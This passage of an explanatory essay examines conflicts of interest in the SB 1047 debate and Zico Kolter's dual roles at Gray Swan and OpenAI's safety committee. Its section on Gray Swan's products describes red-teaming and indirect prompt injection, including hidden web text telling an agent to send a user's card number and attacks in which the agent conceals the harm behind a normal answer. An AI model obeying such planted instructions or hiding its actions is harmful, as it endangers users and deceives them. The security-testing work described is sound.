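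Gray Swan calls Hendrycks an adviser in its statement, while Goldman calls him an investor. His title on the company's website explains most of the difference. He was a co-founder who still advised on strategy, and he owned part of the company. "Investor" is accurate in the loose sense that covers any shareholder, but Goldman gives no evidence that Hendrycks had put in his own money. His equity is what matters for judging the conflict, and readers could not tell from the word "adviser" whether he had any, because some advisers own equity and others don't.

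Little is known about how Hendrycks gave up the shares. Gray Swan announced a decision to divest but did not describe the transaction. Goldman reports that he said on X that he would divest. In November 2024, when he joined the data company Scale AI as an adviser for $12 a year, Goldman quotes him as saying that he had no equity there, "as with other advisory roles". Gray Swan was one of those roles, so he was also confirming that he had divested.

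Hendrycks could have sold the shares, donated them, or returned them to the company. All three would fit the announcement, and there is no public evidence of which he did. A sale would have paid him for any gain in their value. If he returned them and Gray Swan cancelled them, the remaining shareholders, including his co-founders, would each own a slightly larger percentage. If he donated them to CAIS, the non-profit he runs, it would have a financial interest in Gray Swan's success.

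### The $20 million figure

Scott Alexander gave a much larger figure for what Hendrycks gave up on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In a post after the bill's defeat, he wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company equity after "trolls" tried to turn it into a conflict of interest. A reader would naturally assume he meant the Gray Swan stake.

After some readers questioned the claim, Alexander explained in a footnote that the Gray Swan equity was worth far less than $20 million. That figure referred to equity in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which Hendrycks advises and whose shares he says he turned down. The original claim combined his decisions about the two companies.

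The $20 million figure is also implausible given the valuation it implies for Gray Swan. The company would have had to be worth $200 million if Hendrycks owned 10% of it, or $80 million if he owned 25%. Investors sometimes value new AI companies that highly, but Gray Swan had launched that month, and the only contract that Pirate Wires reported was worth about £129,000. Gray Swan did not give the size or value of his stake in its statement, so there is no good alternative figure.

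### How much the bill could have helped Gray Swan

Gray Swan also argued in its statement that SB 1047 and the company dealt with very different aspects of AI safety. This is partly right, but the two overlapped. The bill was about mass casualties and damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars, while most businesses that buy AI security tools worry about smaller harms, such as a chatbot leaking customer data. But the bill required safeguards against misuse, and attacking a model is a standard way to test them. The UK contract covered measuring cyberattack capability, and severe cyberattacks were among the harms that developers would have had to test for.

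However, only the handful of companies that could afford to train a model above the threshold would have had to comply, and these were the developers most able to write their own testing software. The bill came to require outside auditors, but it did not require developers to buy outside tests. Developers who wanted outside help could also turn to others, such as METR, a non-profit that had worked on safety testing with OpenAI and Anthropic. Wiener brought METR's policy director to the June hearing to answer technical questions.

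The large developers had also promised to do much of this testing anyway. The Assembly committee wrote that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures the developers already claimed to follow, and Wiener told the committee that the large labs all said they were doing such evaluations or intended to. If so, most of the demand for testing tools would have existed without the bill, which would have added demand only where a developer would otherwise have broken its promise or tested less thoroughly than the bill required.

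As a rough illustration, suppose that ten developers each bought a contract the size of the UK one (£129,000) every year. Gray Swan would take in about £1.3 million a year. If investors valued the company at ten times its annual revenue, those contracts would add about £13 million to its value, and a founder's 10% stake would gain about £1.3 million. But £129,000 may be too low a price for testing a model that costs over $100 million to train. If each developer paid $1 million instead, the stake would gain $10 million. If the developers would have bought four-fifths of this testing without any law, the gain due to SB 1047 would be about £260,000 in the first case and $2 million in the second. All of these numbers are invented, including the 10% stake, except the size of the UK contract and the $100 million threshold.

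On these assumptions, the bill could have made a founder much richer without creating a large industry. That potential gain is enough to count as a financial interest, but the limited size of the industry suggests that Gorrell's larger claim, about power over the whole AI industry, was exaggerated. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Gray Swan's tests would have become the standard only if those bodies or the developers themselves had preferred them to all others.

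The audit rules could also have helped indirectly. Under the final text, an auditor who knowingly misrepresented something important could face a fine, and developers had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Both rules would have made well-documented tests more valuable, and automated tools are good at producing records. But a developer could have kept its models below the threshold or delayed a release to avoid the law, and would then have needed less testing.

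### What the divestment removed, and what it left

Before July 25, Hendrycks had at least an apparent conflict of interest and, by Davis and Stark's definition, probably an actual one, although there is no evidence that his stake changed anything he wrote or said. Whether the conflict was actual depends partly on whom he owed impartial judgement. Legislators knew that he favoured the bill, because an organisation linked to his was sponsoring it, so they could treat his testimony as advocacy. But they would probably have assumed that he was speaking as the head of a charity, with no shares in a company the bill might help. He also had a duty to CAIS, as its director, to judge the bill by the charity's purpose, and a private stake in such a company is the kind of interest that the definition covers.

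University disclosure rules would not have revealed Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan, since he worked for a non-profit and was not doing funded research when he campaigned for the bill. The final bill's only conflict rule applied to members of the board that would oversee the new rules, who could not have a financial interest in any entity the board regulated. This might not have excluded a Gray Swan shareholder, since the company sold tools to developers and did not train models above the threshold.

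Giving up the shares removed Hendrycks's most direct financial incentive to support SB 1047, because he would have gained nothing as a shareholder if the bill had become law and Gray Swan's value had doubled. He also gave up any later increase in value unrelated to the bill, so the divestment probably cost him money, even if the shares were worth little that July.

Alexander treats the decision as a sign that Hendrycks is incorruptible. It is some evidence about his priorities, because he could have kept the shares and stepped back from the bill instead. But opponents were using the stake to discredit a campaign he had worked on for a year or more, and divesting took away their best argument. The decision therefore doesn't show whether he cared more about AI risk or about winning.

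The company's statement covered only Hendrycks's shares. He was still advising Gray Swan, and his co-founders were colleagues whose wealth depended on it. Loyalty to colleagues is a much weaker reason for suspicion than owning part of the company, though, and few people could work in a small research field without it. He also still led CAIS, a non-profit whose reputation and donations depended on people taking AI risk seriously. That interest predated Gray Swan, and selling his shares could not have removed it. Pirate Wires put CAIS's grants from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, at around $10 million.

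Divestment also could not change the fact that Hendrycks had publicly promoted the bill and testified for it while he owned the shares. If he had announced the stake before the July 2 hearing, legislators could have asked him about Shade and who would buy it. They could still ask after July 25, and he no longer had a reported stake in Gray Swan when the August amendments set the bill's final audit rules.

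Critics could therefore reasonably ask Hendrycks for disclosure, but his financial interest was a weak explanation of why the bill existed. CAIS had been warning about extinction since at least May 2023, and the Action Fund was working on the bill well before Gray Swan launched. The bill also covered so few potential customers that someone who mainly wanted to sell testing software would be unlikely to have chosen it. The same questions about disclosure and motive apply to professors on the other side of the debate, some of whom had startups of their own.

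### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28 and the Senate passed it on August 29, by votes that Astral Codex Ten gives as 49 to 15 and 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In the passage of his veto letter that Alexander quotes, Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He doesn't mention auditors or Gray Swan in that passage.

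The veto also gave a rough indication of how costly investors expected the bill to be. Alexander points out that prediction markets had put its chance of becoming law at 33% the day before. If investors had expected the bill to seriously harm AI companies, share prices should have risen after the veto. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. Alexander supported the bill, but the prices are public. They suggest that investors expected compliance to cost the large companies very little. They provide almost no evidence about Gray Swan, because a contract too small to affect Alphabet's share price could still be the largest a new startup had ever signed.

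Newsom then convened a working group to draw up a framework for regulating frontier models, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next bill. SB 1047's annual audit requirement, which would have begun in January 2026, never took effect.

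## August 2024 to 2025: professors with startups who opposed the bill

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, was one of the best-known academic opponents of SB 1047, though she is not mainly a safety researcher. She is famous for ImageNet, a large image database used to train and test vision models. Fortune published her article against the bill on August 6, 2024, twelve days after Gray Swan announced Hendrycks's divestment. At the time, she was running World Labs, an AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was also campaigning against the bill. Critics had asked why Hendrycks promoted SB 1047 without disclosing his shares, and the same question applies to Li's opposition to it.

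### Li's article in Fortune

World Labs builds AI models of three-dimensional spaces. Fortune's short profile *Fei-Fei Li* names her as cofounder and chief executive and puts the company's initial funding at $230 million, with Andreessen Horowitz among the three lead investors. It doesn't give her shareholding, though founders nearly always have one. She took temporary leave from her professorship but continued to oversee Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

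In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) objected that SB 1047 would make a model's original developer liable when someone else misused it, although no developer can predict every use. The bill also required a "kill switch", a way to shut a large model down, and she expected programmers to avoid building on software that might disappear. She argued that students and academic researchers would suffer because they rely on open models, which anyone can download. She conceded that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but warned that more public funding could push them over it. She offered to help Wiener write a better law.

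The author line described Li only as a computer scientist "widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI.'" Neither that line nor the article mentions World Labs or Andreessen Horowitz, although she argued that the bill would hurt "little tech", a term for startups. Fortune's editors may have written the author line, so they may be partly responsible for the omission. Founders could identify themselves in the magazine's commentary section. In the headline of one article linked below Li's, the writer mentions running an AI startup.

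Others then cited Li as an academic. The next day, the California Chamber of Commerce's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* promoted her article and introduced her by her positions at Stanford. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, used her as its example of opposition from "civil society and the public sector". Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi and eight other members of Congress had sided with Li, whom it called a Stanford computer scientist and former Google researcher. Some of these readers might have given her argument less weight, or at least classified it differently, if her article had mentioned her company.

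That October, Garrison Lovely, who supported the bill, complained in The Guardian that Li had never disclosed running a billion-dollar startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and that she had "parroted" the firm's misleading talking points. Li does not appear to have replied publicly about disclosure, and Lovely's article includes no comment from her.

The charge that Li parroted Andreessen Horowitz is weaker than the charge of non-disclosure. The firm wrote to Wiener on August 2 that the bill would hinder innovation and investment, and Li made a similar case four days later, but many other opponents were making the same arguments. On July 15, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) had already listed Li among the bill's critics, along with Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist. Lovely gives no evidence that the firm asked Li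 to write her article.

### The letter asking for a veto

After the legislature passed the bill, opponents collected signatures for an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto it. The list of signatories had 228 entries when the organisers last updated it in mid-September, including at least four duplicates. Most signatories were founders, executives, investors or engineers. Nine were professors, and three of them, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia of Berkeley, are the first names on the list. The other six professors are LeCun and Julian Togelius of New York University, Surya Ganguli of Stanford, William Wang of UC Santa Barbara, Xin Eric Wang of UC Santa Cruz and Zhiyu Chen of the University of Texas at Dallas.

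All nine are listed only by their university titles, though at least two had senior company roles. LeCun, listed with his New York University chair, was also well known to work for Meta, which opposed the bill and trained models so large that SB 1047 could well have covered the company. Stoica declared in July 2025 that he was executive chairman of Databricks and Anyscale, which sell software for data and AI work. Neither man's company title shows how many shares he owns.

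Signatories of the veto letter could list company roles. One doctoral student gave his affiliation as "University of Pittsburgh and AMD", the chip maker, and three people signed as staff of Andreessen Horowitz or its cryptocurrency arm. The letter also shares wording with one that the firm had published in the summer, including a warning of a "downstream chilling effect not only on AI investment and expansion" but on small businesses. Whoever drafted the veto letter probably had a copy of the firm's letter, but the professors may not have known where the wording came from.

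One signatory, Jan Alberts, added a message accusing the bill's supporters of setting up companies to profit from it. This fairly described the worry about Gray Swan. Newsom could not have learned from the list that some professors who opposed the bill also had company interests.

### Song's proposal and the event with Andreessen Horowitz

On September 24, while Newsom was still considering the bill, 17 academics, including Li and Stoica, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), a proposal that Dawn Song had helped to lead. It cited the dispute over SB 1047 as a sign that researchers disagreed about what evidence policy should rest on. It argued that "highly committal" policy should meet "a high evidentiary standard", and that significant laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. The proposal did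 not ask for a veto, but a governor reading it in the week of his decision could easily take it as advice to wait.

The proposal recommended measuring marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. It also called for more transparency from developers, laboratory tests that attack models, reports of harm after release and stronger defences against misuse. The academics wanted researchers to agree in advance on which policy should follow if a given danger appeared, which they could do even if they disagreed about whether it would appear. For example, they might agree that a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon should trigger compulsory security measures.

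The 17 authors listed only universities and research institutes. When an enlarged group published a revised version in July 2025, at least seven of the original authors declared company roles. Li declared World Labs, and Stoica declared his two chairmanships. Sanjeev Arora worked part-time at Meta, and Yejin Choi consulted for the chip maker NVIDIA. Song, Sanmi Koyejo and Percy Liang all had roles at Virtue AI, a safety-tool company. Some of these roles may have begun after September 2024, so not all seven necessarily had something to declare the first time.

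The revision also dropped the demand for a high standard of evidence, and its authors acknowledged that people have used appeals to evidence to justify inaction. Critics had raised that objection between the two versions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites the original proposal along with an Andreessen Horowitz essay titled "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst". The proposal and the essay are similar, but an academic has an ordinary professional reason to want evidence before legislation. Song's company interests don't clearly favor light regulation either, since compulsory testing could bring customers to a company that sells safety tools.

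In December 2024 Song appeared at a Fortune event with Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who had fought the bill. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, quotes Casado: "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" He said that he should have a voice but shouldn't drive the conversation, and that he hoped academics and technologists would inform policymakers. Song said there was "a madness about AI regulation", citing 120 federal proposals in a year and 600 more in the states. She complained that legislators were rushing and overlooking unintended consequences.

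Casado was more open about his bias than most people in this dispute. But his solution works only if the academics are more independent than he is. His firm had invested in Li's company, and Li was one of the proposal's best-known authors. A policymaker who followed his advice and turned to Li would still need to know about the investment.

### California's working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help lead the state's work on rules for AI, together with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the Carnegie Endowment's president, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). This time Fortune did mention her company, reporting in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) that World Labs had raised $230 million and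 that Li had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047.

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, objected that the governor's task force consisted of a professor who had opposed the bill and had her own AI startup. That was true of Li, but the task force also included Cuéllar and Chayes. It also consulted people from both sides of the debate over the bill. Gonzalez, who had signed the veto letter, was a senior adviser, as were Song and Liang. Stoica reviewed the draft, but so did Yoshua Bengio, one of the bill's most prominent supporters.

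California does not appear to have published a conflict-of-interest rule for the group's members. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out on June 17, 2025. In its list of contributors, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) give universities and think tanks "for identification purposes only", with no company roles. They do disclose in a footnote that some of them had also written the federal advisory committee's recommendation that their chapter on reporting AI incidents builds on.

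Li's company was public knowledge by then, so readers could learn of it elsewhere. Cuéllar's position was probably less well known. In July 2025, a month after the report, he declared that he sat on the board of Inflection AI. The contributors themselves used the oil industry, whose private climate research had contradicted its public statements, to draw a lesson about independence. They recommended outside checks on AI companies' safety claims partly to avoid conflicts of interest.

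The group recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the state protect whistleblowers and outside testers. It also rejected the idea that policymakers must wait for harm to occur, pointing out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. This position falls short of demanding a high evidentiary standard. If Li's stake had determined the outcome, the report might have favoured very light regulation. The evidence about her own influence is still weak, because she was one of three leaders and rules for the largest developers would have cost World Labs little.

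Senator Scott Wiener then drew on the recommendations for SB 53. His office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* describes a bill that requires large AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days, and bars them from punishing employees who reveal serious risks. The bill imposes no new liability for harms caused by AI; liability had been one of Li's main objections to SB 1047. It also omits SB 1047's compulsory outside audits, which had put Gray Swan in the news. Newsom signed SB 53 in autumn 2025.

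### Would SB 1047 have covered the professors' startups?

Supporters of the bill said on their website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that it would leave nearly all startups unaffected. To pass the $100 million cost threshold, World Labs would have had to spend at least 43% of its $230 million training a single model.

A rough calculation gives an even higher cost. If a good 2024 AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the bill's other threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. That would cost about $139 million, or 60% of the company's initial funding, and World Labs also had to pay its staff. It could have crossed the threshold later with more money, but in August 2024 the bill was very unlikely to cover it soon.

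Fortune (2025) reports that World Labs released its first commercial product, Marble, in November 2025, and that customers use it to make downloadable 3D worlds from prompts. Such a tool seems unlikely to cause mass casualties, but the bill's thresholds were based on computing power and cost, so it would still have covered a large enough model of this kind.

The bill set a lower threshold of $10 million for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further. World Labs could have afforded to spend that much. But the threshold applied to companies that modified a model already covered by the bill, and most startups would spend far less on fine-tuning.

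The bill could also have affected startups it didn't cover. If Meta had stopped releasing large open models because of it, companies that built products on them would have had to pay for an alternative. Investors might have become less willing to fund AI companies in California. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said in an interview published by the firm that founders and investors felt blindsided and feared other states would copy the law. Stoica's companies, which serve businesses that build with AI, had more reason to worry about these effects than World Labs did. The effects were uncertain, but an investor in dozens of AI startups would reasonably care about them.

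### A direct interest and a diffuse one

One argument is that if Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan was a conflict of interest, so was Li's in World Labs. Hendrycks supported a bill that could have brought his company customers, and Li opposed the bill, which her investors considered bad for startups. Neither announced their stake when they addressed the public or the legislature.

The usual reply is that Hendrycks had a direct interest in the bill, while Li shared a diffuse interest in light regulation with thousands of founders. The distinction is sound, but a diffuse interest can be worth as much money. For example, a founder who owns 10% of a company valued at $1 billion would lose $1 million if a law reduced that value by 1%. That loss is within the range of the invented estimates above for a Gray Swan founder's gain from SB 1047. The 1% is also invented, and it may be too high, since share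 prices moved little after the veto.

Knowing about a direct interest helps more in judging particular clauses. A legislator who knew of Gray Swan could have examined the testing provisions with extra care. A founder's wish for light regulation is a reason to oppose almost any costly AI law, so it does little to explain why she opposed SB 1047. But that wish can outlast a single bill, and Li still led World Labs while she was helping to design the framework that replaced SB 1047.

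Her relationship with her investors could also have been a conflict of interest. Davis and Stark's definition covers loyalty and influence as well as money, and a founder who expects to raise more funds has a reason to avoid angering her backers, even if SB 1047 had never affected World Labs. There is no public evidence that Andreessen Horowitz pressured her, and she may have chosen investors who already shared her views.

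The two cases are therefore most alike on disclosure. Li could have mentioned World Labs in one sentence, just as Hendrycks could have mentioned Gray Swan at the July hearing. They are less alike on divestment, because Hendrycks could give up his shares and keep advising, while a chief executive who gave up hers would still have the job, the salary and the investors. Hendrycks also had a larger role in the bill, because his organisation co-sponsored it, while Li wrote an opinion piece. Li's later position on the working group gave her a more formal public duty than either of them had in the summer of 2024.

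### Checking the arguments themselves

Some of Li's claims can be checked without knowing what she owned, and her critics were right on the narrow point about downloaded models being shut down. Marcus, a retired New York University professor who supported the bill, replied to her in an open letter that, as he read the latest text, the kill-switch requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* called her claim about open source false. The Carnegie Endowment also noted amendments limiting key requirements to models "controlled by the developer".

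That correction does not address her broader worry that a developer who might be sued over later misuse could decide not to release a model at all. The exemption for downloaded copies would not help if the model were never released. Marcus answered that the bill concerned only extreme harms and required reasonable safeguards, not the prediction of every misuse. Informed people disagreed about how cautious developers would have become, which is a matter of judgement.

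Li's article was also selective in calling for more public investment in academic AI without mentioning that SB 1047 would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Her company's interests do little to explain the omission, since a startup might have used the cluster too, and advocates on all sides leave out facts that complicate their case.

Marcus never mentioned World Labs, and he wrote that he was sure Li had argued in good faith. He signed the letter with his former company and his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, so readers could see that his reputation, and perhaps some of his income, depended on the subject. Leaving the book out would not have made his objections any better or worse. But politicians without technical training could compare the kill-switch clause with Li's description of it much more easily than they could test her forecast that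 it would "devastate the open-source community". They had to judge the forecast partly by who was making it, and Fortune had identified Li only as a famous computer scientist.

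## 2024 to 2026: faculty-founded safety firms and their customers

Gray Swan found customers even though SB 1047 never became law. In May 2026 the company announced that it had raised $40 million and had more than 20 customers, including AI labs and other large businesses. In that announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, Link (2026) also counted 11 recent system cards that cite the company's work, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks.

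Zico Kolter, one of the Carnegie Mellon professors who founded Gray Swan, holds a senior position at the company, which tests OpenAI's models. He also chairs the OpenAI committee that judges whether new models are safe to release and can hold them back.

### What Gray Swan sells

Gray Swan has three main products. The one it launched with, Shade, is an automated red-teaming tool. It attacks a model with methods that real attackers have used, both before the model's release and whenever the customer's engineers change the software. For example, if a bank rewrote the instructions for its customer-service chatbot, Shade could run overnight, trying to make the new version reveal another customer's balance.

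Cygnal monitors AI models already in use and blocks anything that breaks rules written by the customer. These rules can be much narrower than a lab's idea of safety. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, a public conversation with the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, Kolter gave the example of a customer-service chatbot that writes code when a user asks. A lab wouldn't consider that dangerous, but the business paying for the chatbot would want to stop it.

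The third product, Arena, is a website where people compete for prize money by breaking AI models. In October 2026, Gray Swan launched a contest there on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read while doing a task. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare hotel prices, and one hotel's page might contain hidden text telling the agent to send the user's card number to a stranger. A March 2026 paper on an earlier contest, listed in Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*, covered attacks that also conceal themselves, so that the agent does the harm and then gives the user a normal-looking answer.

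Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for the October contest, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for labs, where vetted attackers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes work on models that lack their usual safeguards.

Link writes that the Arena contests have produced more than a million records of attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train its other two products, Shade and Cygnal. A lab that sponsors a prize therefore helps pay for data that improves a product Gray Swan sells to banks and other businesses, as well as learning where its own model is weak.

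Shlegeris asked Kolter, as a sceptical investor might, why the labs wouldn't do all of this themselves. Kolter answered that they would largely do their own robustness work, because they regard it as a core part of their business. Labs instead buy assessment from Gray Swan, through automated tools and Arena. Most customers for protection are other businesses, which differ in what they want their chatbots to refuse.

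### Why the labs' names matter

The labs may be worth more to Gray Swan as references than as paying customers. Jake Flomenberg, a partner at Wing Venture Capital, which co-led the $40 million round, said in the announcement that labs name Gray Swan in their system cards and that corporate security teams now apply the same standard. A bank that can't judge a security tool can still see that OpenAI uses it. Losing OpenAI could therefore cost Gray Swan sales to unrelated companies.

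This gives Gray Swan a reason to stay on good terms with the labs, but it has no obvious reason to flatter their models. Its other customers want a tester that finds flaws, and a contest in which nobody broke anything would yield little useful data. Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive, told Kahn that in the first contest, in September 2024, people jailbroke models from every company, tricking them into ignoring their safeguards. Some Chinese open models could be broken within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever attackers could usually break them within about a day. Results like these would be much more awkward for a company that sold safety certificates.

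Snowflake, the data company that bought TruEra's platform in 2024, also has ties to Gray Swan. Its venture fund invested in the round, it has built Cygnal into its own AI services, and its security chief praised Gray Swan in the announcement. The announcement also lists the fund among the investors, so readers could see these ties.

Gray Swan did not announce its valuation. Investors at this stage often buy about a fifth of a startup. If they did so here, the company was worth $200 million, and each 1% of it was worth $2 million on paper. Kolter's and Fredrikson's shareholdings do not appear to be public. On the same assumption, each percentage point Hendrycks gave up when he divested in 2024 would have shrunk to 0.8% in this round and would now be worth about $1.6 million.

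### Kolter's roles

Carnegie Mellon made Kolter head of its machine learning department in June 2024. On August 8, two weeks after Gray Swan announced Hendrycks's divestment, OpenAI (2024) announced that Kolter was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI described him as chief technical adviser at Gray Swan and did not mention that he had co-founded the firm. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* used the same title. Gorrell had complained that summer when Hendrycks called himself an adviser.

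Kolter's role in founding Gray Swan was public. Pirate Wires had reported it, and Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, a biography for a 2025 conference, lists him as co-founder and chief technical adviser of Gray Swan and as chief expert at Bosch, the German engineering company. By May 2026 Gray Swan was calling him its chief scientist. The new title may mean he had taken on more work there while chairing the OpenAI committee, although startups often assign titles loosely.

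He became the committee's chair in September 2024, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left it. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman's removal seemed to be a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. The other members at the time were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

The job became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions, including that the committee's chair sit on the non-profit's board but not the company's. O'Brien (2025) notes in an Associated Press profile, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that Kolter and California's attorney general are the only people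 named in the state's long agreement with OpenAI. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could request delays until OpenAI had dealt with particular risks. The profile mentions his student days at Georgetown University but not Gray Swan.

Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a model, because its proceedings are confidential. In May 2026, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of OpenAI's promises by lawyers at two advocacy groups, treats this as encouraging but notes that outsiders still don't know when or why the committee acted.

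### From customer to evaluator to overseer

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new agent. It asks Gray Swan to attack the agent, or enters the agent in a contest, and learns how often the attacks succeed. OpenAI cites the work in the system card. The committee reviews the model's safety, presumably after seeing the same results, and decides whether to ask for a delay. Kolter may then be weighing evidence from a company he co-founded about a product made by that company's customer.

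OpenAI and Gray Swan do not appear to have published what OpenAI pays Gray Swan, and there is no public evidence that the committee has discussed a Gray Swan result. The subject has probably come up, though, since Gray Swan describes its tests as part of the labs' safety process before release.

This is a conflict of interest by Davis and Stark's definition, even if Kolter's shareholding turns out to be small. He owes the Foundation impartial judgement about OpenAI's models, and he holds a senior position at a firm that benefits from OpenAI's goodwill. There is no evidence that the conflict has affected his decisions.

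It is also unclear which way the conflict would push him. A chair might go easy on OpenAI for fear of losing a customer, or be too strict in order to sell more testing. The chair might also give Gray Swan's results too much weight when another tester's results disagreed, because people find it difficult to doubt tests that their own colleagues designed.

The interest in selling tests could matter most when OpenAI sets its general rules. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes working with third parties to evaluate models and stress-test their safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, designed to comply with California's SB 53 and a European code of practice, which says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. A committee that cared about safety could reasonably insist on keeping the stronger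 wording, which would also protect the market for Gray Swan's assessment tools. The recommendation would be good advice whether it came from concern for safety or from commercial interest, but an outsider could not tell which from the recommendation alone.

Gray Swan also tests models for OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sometimes before release. Its chief scientist, Kolter, has access to confidential safety information at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that he has passed information between Gray Swan and OpenAI. But a competitor sending an unreleased model to a private arena might want to know which results he can see, and OpenAI might want similar assurance about its own confidential information.

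### Published rules and payments

Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), on safety and security issues OpenAI's board must consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The rule also covers matters arising from the decisions of the committee's members. Read literally, it would bar directors from considering how a decision might affect Gray Swan, but it does not settle who should be recused. Hagendorff and Meding cite medical studies in which doctors denied a bias they went on to show, which is a reason to doubt that people can ignore an interest when told to.

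OpenAI's non-profit reported on its 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* that it had a written conflict-of-interest policy, required directors to declare their interests every year, and monitored compliance. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not disclosed the policy's details, although the agreements with the attorneys general require the company to have one.

The non-profit also reported no business transactions with its directors or with companies they control. This is very weak evidence about Gray Swan, because the answer covers only the non-profit, which spent $7.8 million in 2024, nearly all of it on grants. OpenAI's operating companies develop the models and would presumably pay for testing them. The form also applies minimum amounts and counts a company as controlled only above 35% ownership, so a director could own a large minority stake in a supplier without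 the supplier counting as controlled.

Organisations related to OpenAI paid Kolter $53,494 in 2024 for his board seat, which the non-profit's tax return lists at an average of five hours a week. He joined in August, so a full year at that rate would come to about $134,000, close to the $140,000 that three other directors received. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a database entry on the non-profit's tax filings, shows that the outside directors were unpaid in 2023. If the guess about Gray Swan's value is roughly right, 1% of the company is worth about 15 years of his board pay.

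No published rule appears to require Kolter to recuse himself from decisions involving Gray Swan, and neither OpenAI nor Carnegie Mellon mentioned one when he joined the board. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, to the committee. Christiano also advises the US government centre that evaluates AI models. According to a note at the end of the announcement, he will recuse himself in his government role from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The announcement names Kolter as the committee's chair but includes no recusal commitment for him.

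Kolter may have a private arrangement. Companies often record recusals in unpublished minutes, and universities seldom publish the plans they draw up for faculty with startups. Carnegie Mellon's announcement lists his outside jobs but gives no terms for managing them. As a department head, he presumably also has some say over colleagues' and students' work. A university would normally want to keep that role separate from his company's business, and Carnegie Mellon may well have done so. Still, one sentence is enough to tell the public about a recusal, as in the Christiano note.

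### The case for having Kolter in the chair

The usual defence is that few people know enough about how AI models fail to question OpenAI's engineers, and that most of those who do have ties to the industry. Kolter is very well qualified. In 2023 he, Fredrikson, Andy Zou and others published the first automated method for jailbreaking language models, which worked on ChatGPT among other systems. Having publicly embarrassed OpenAI, he was a less comfortable choice for the company than many others. The Bradford Era (2024), a Pennsylvania newspaper, quoted him when he was appointed: "You can’t rely on companies to do all their own auditing." He was right, and Gray Swan uses the same argument to sell its services.

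Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for Hendrycks's Action Fund, told O'Brien in 2025 that Kolter had the right background and seemed a good choice. By then Calvin was general counsel at Encode, an advocacy group, and OpenAI had sent a subpoena to his home, so he had little reason to favor the company or its directors. He was also one of the five lawyers who signed the critical review of September 2026.

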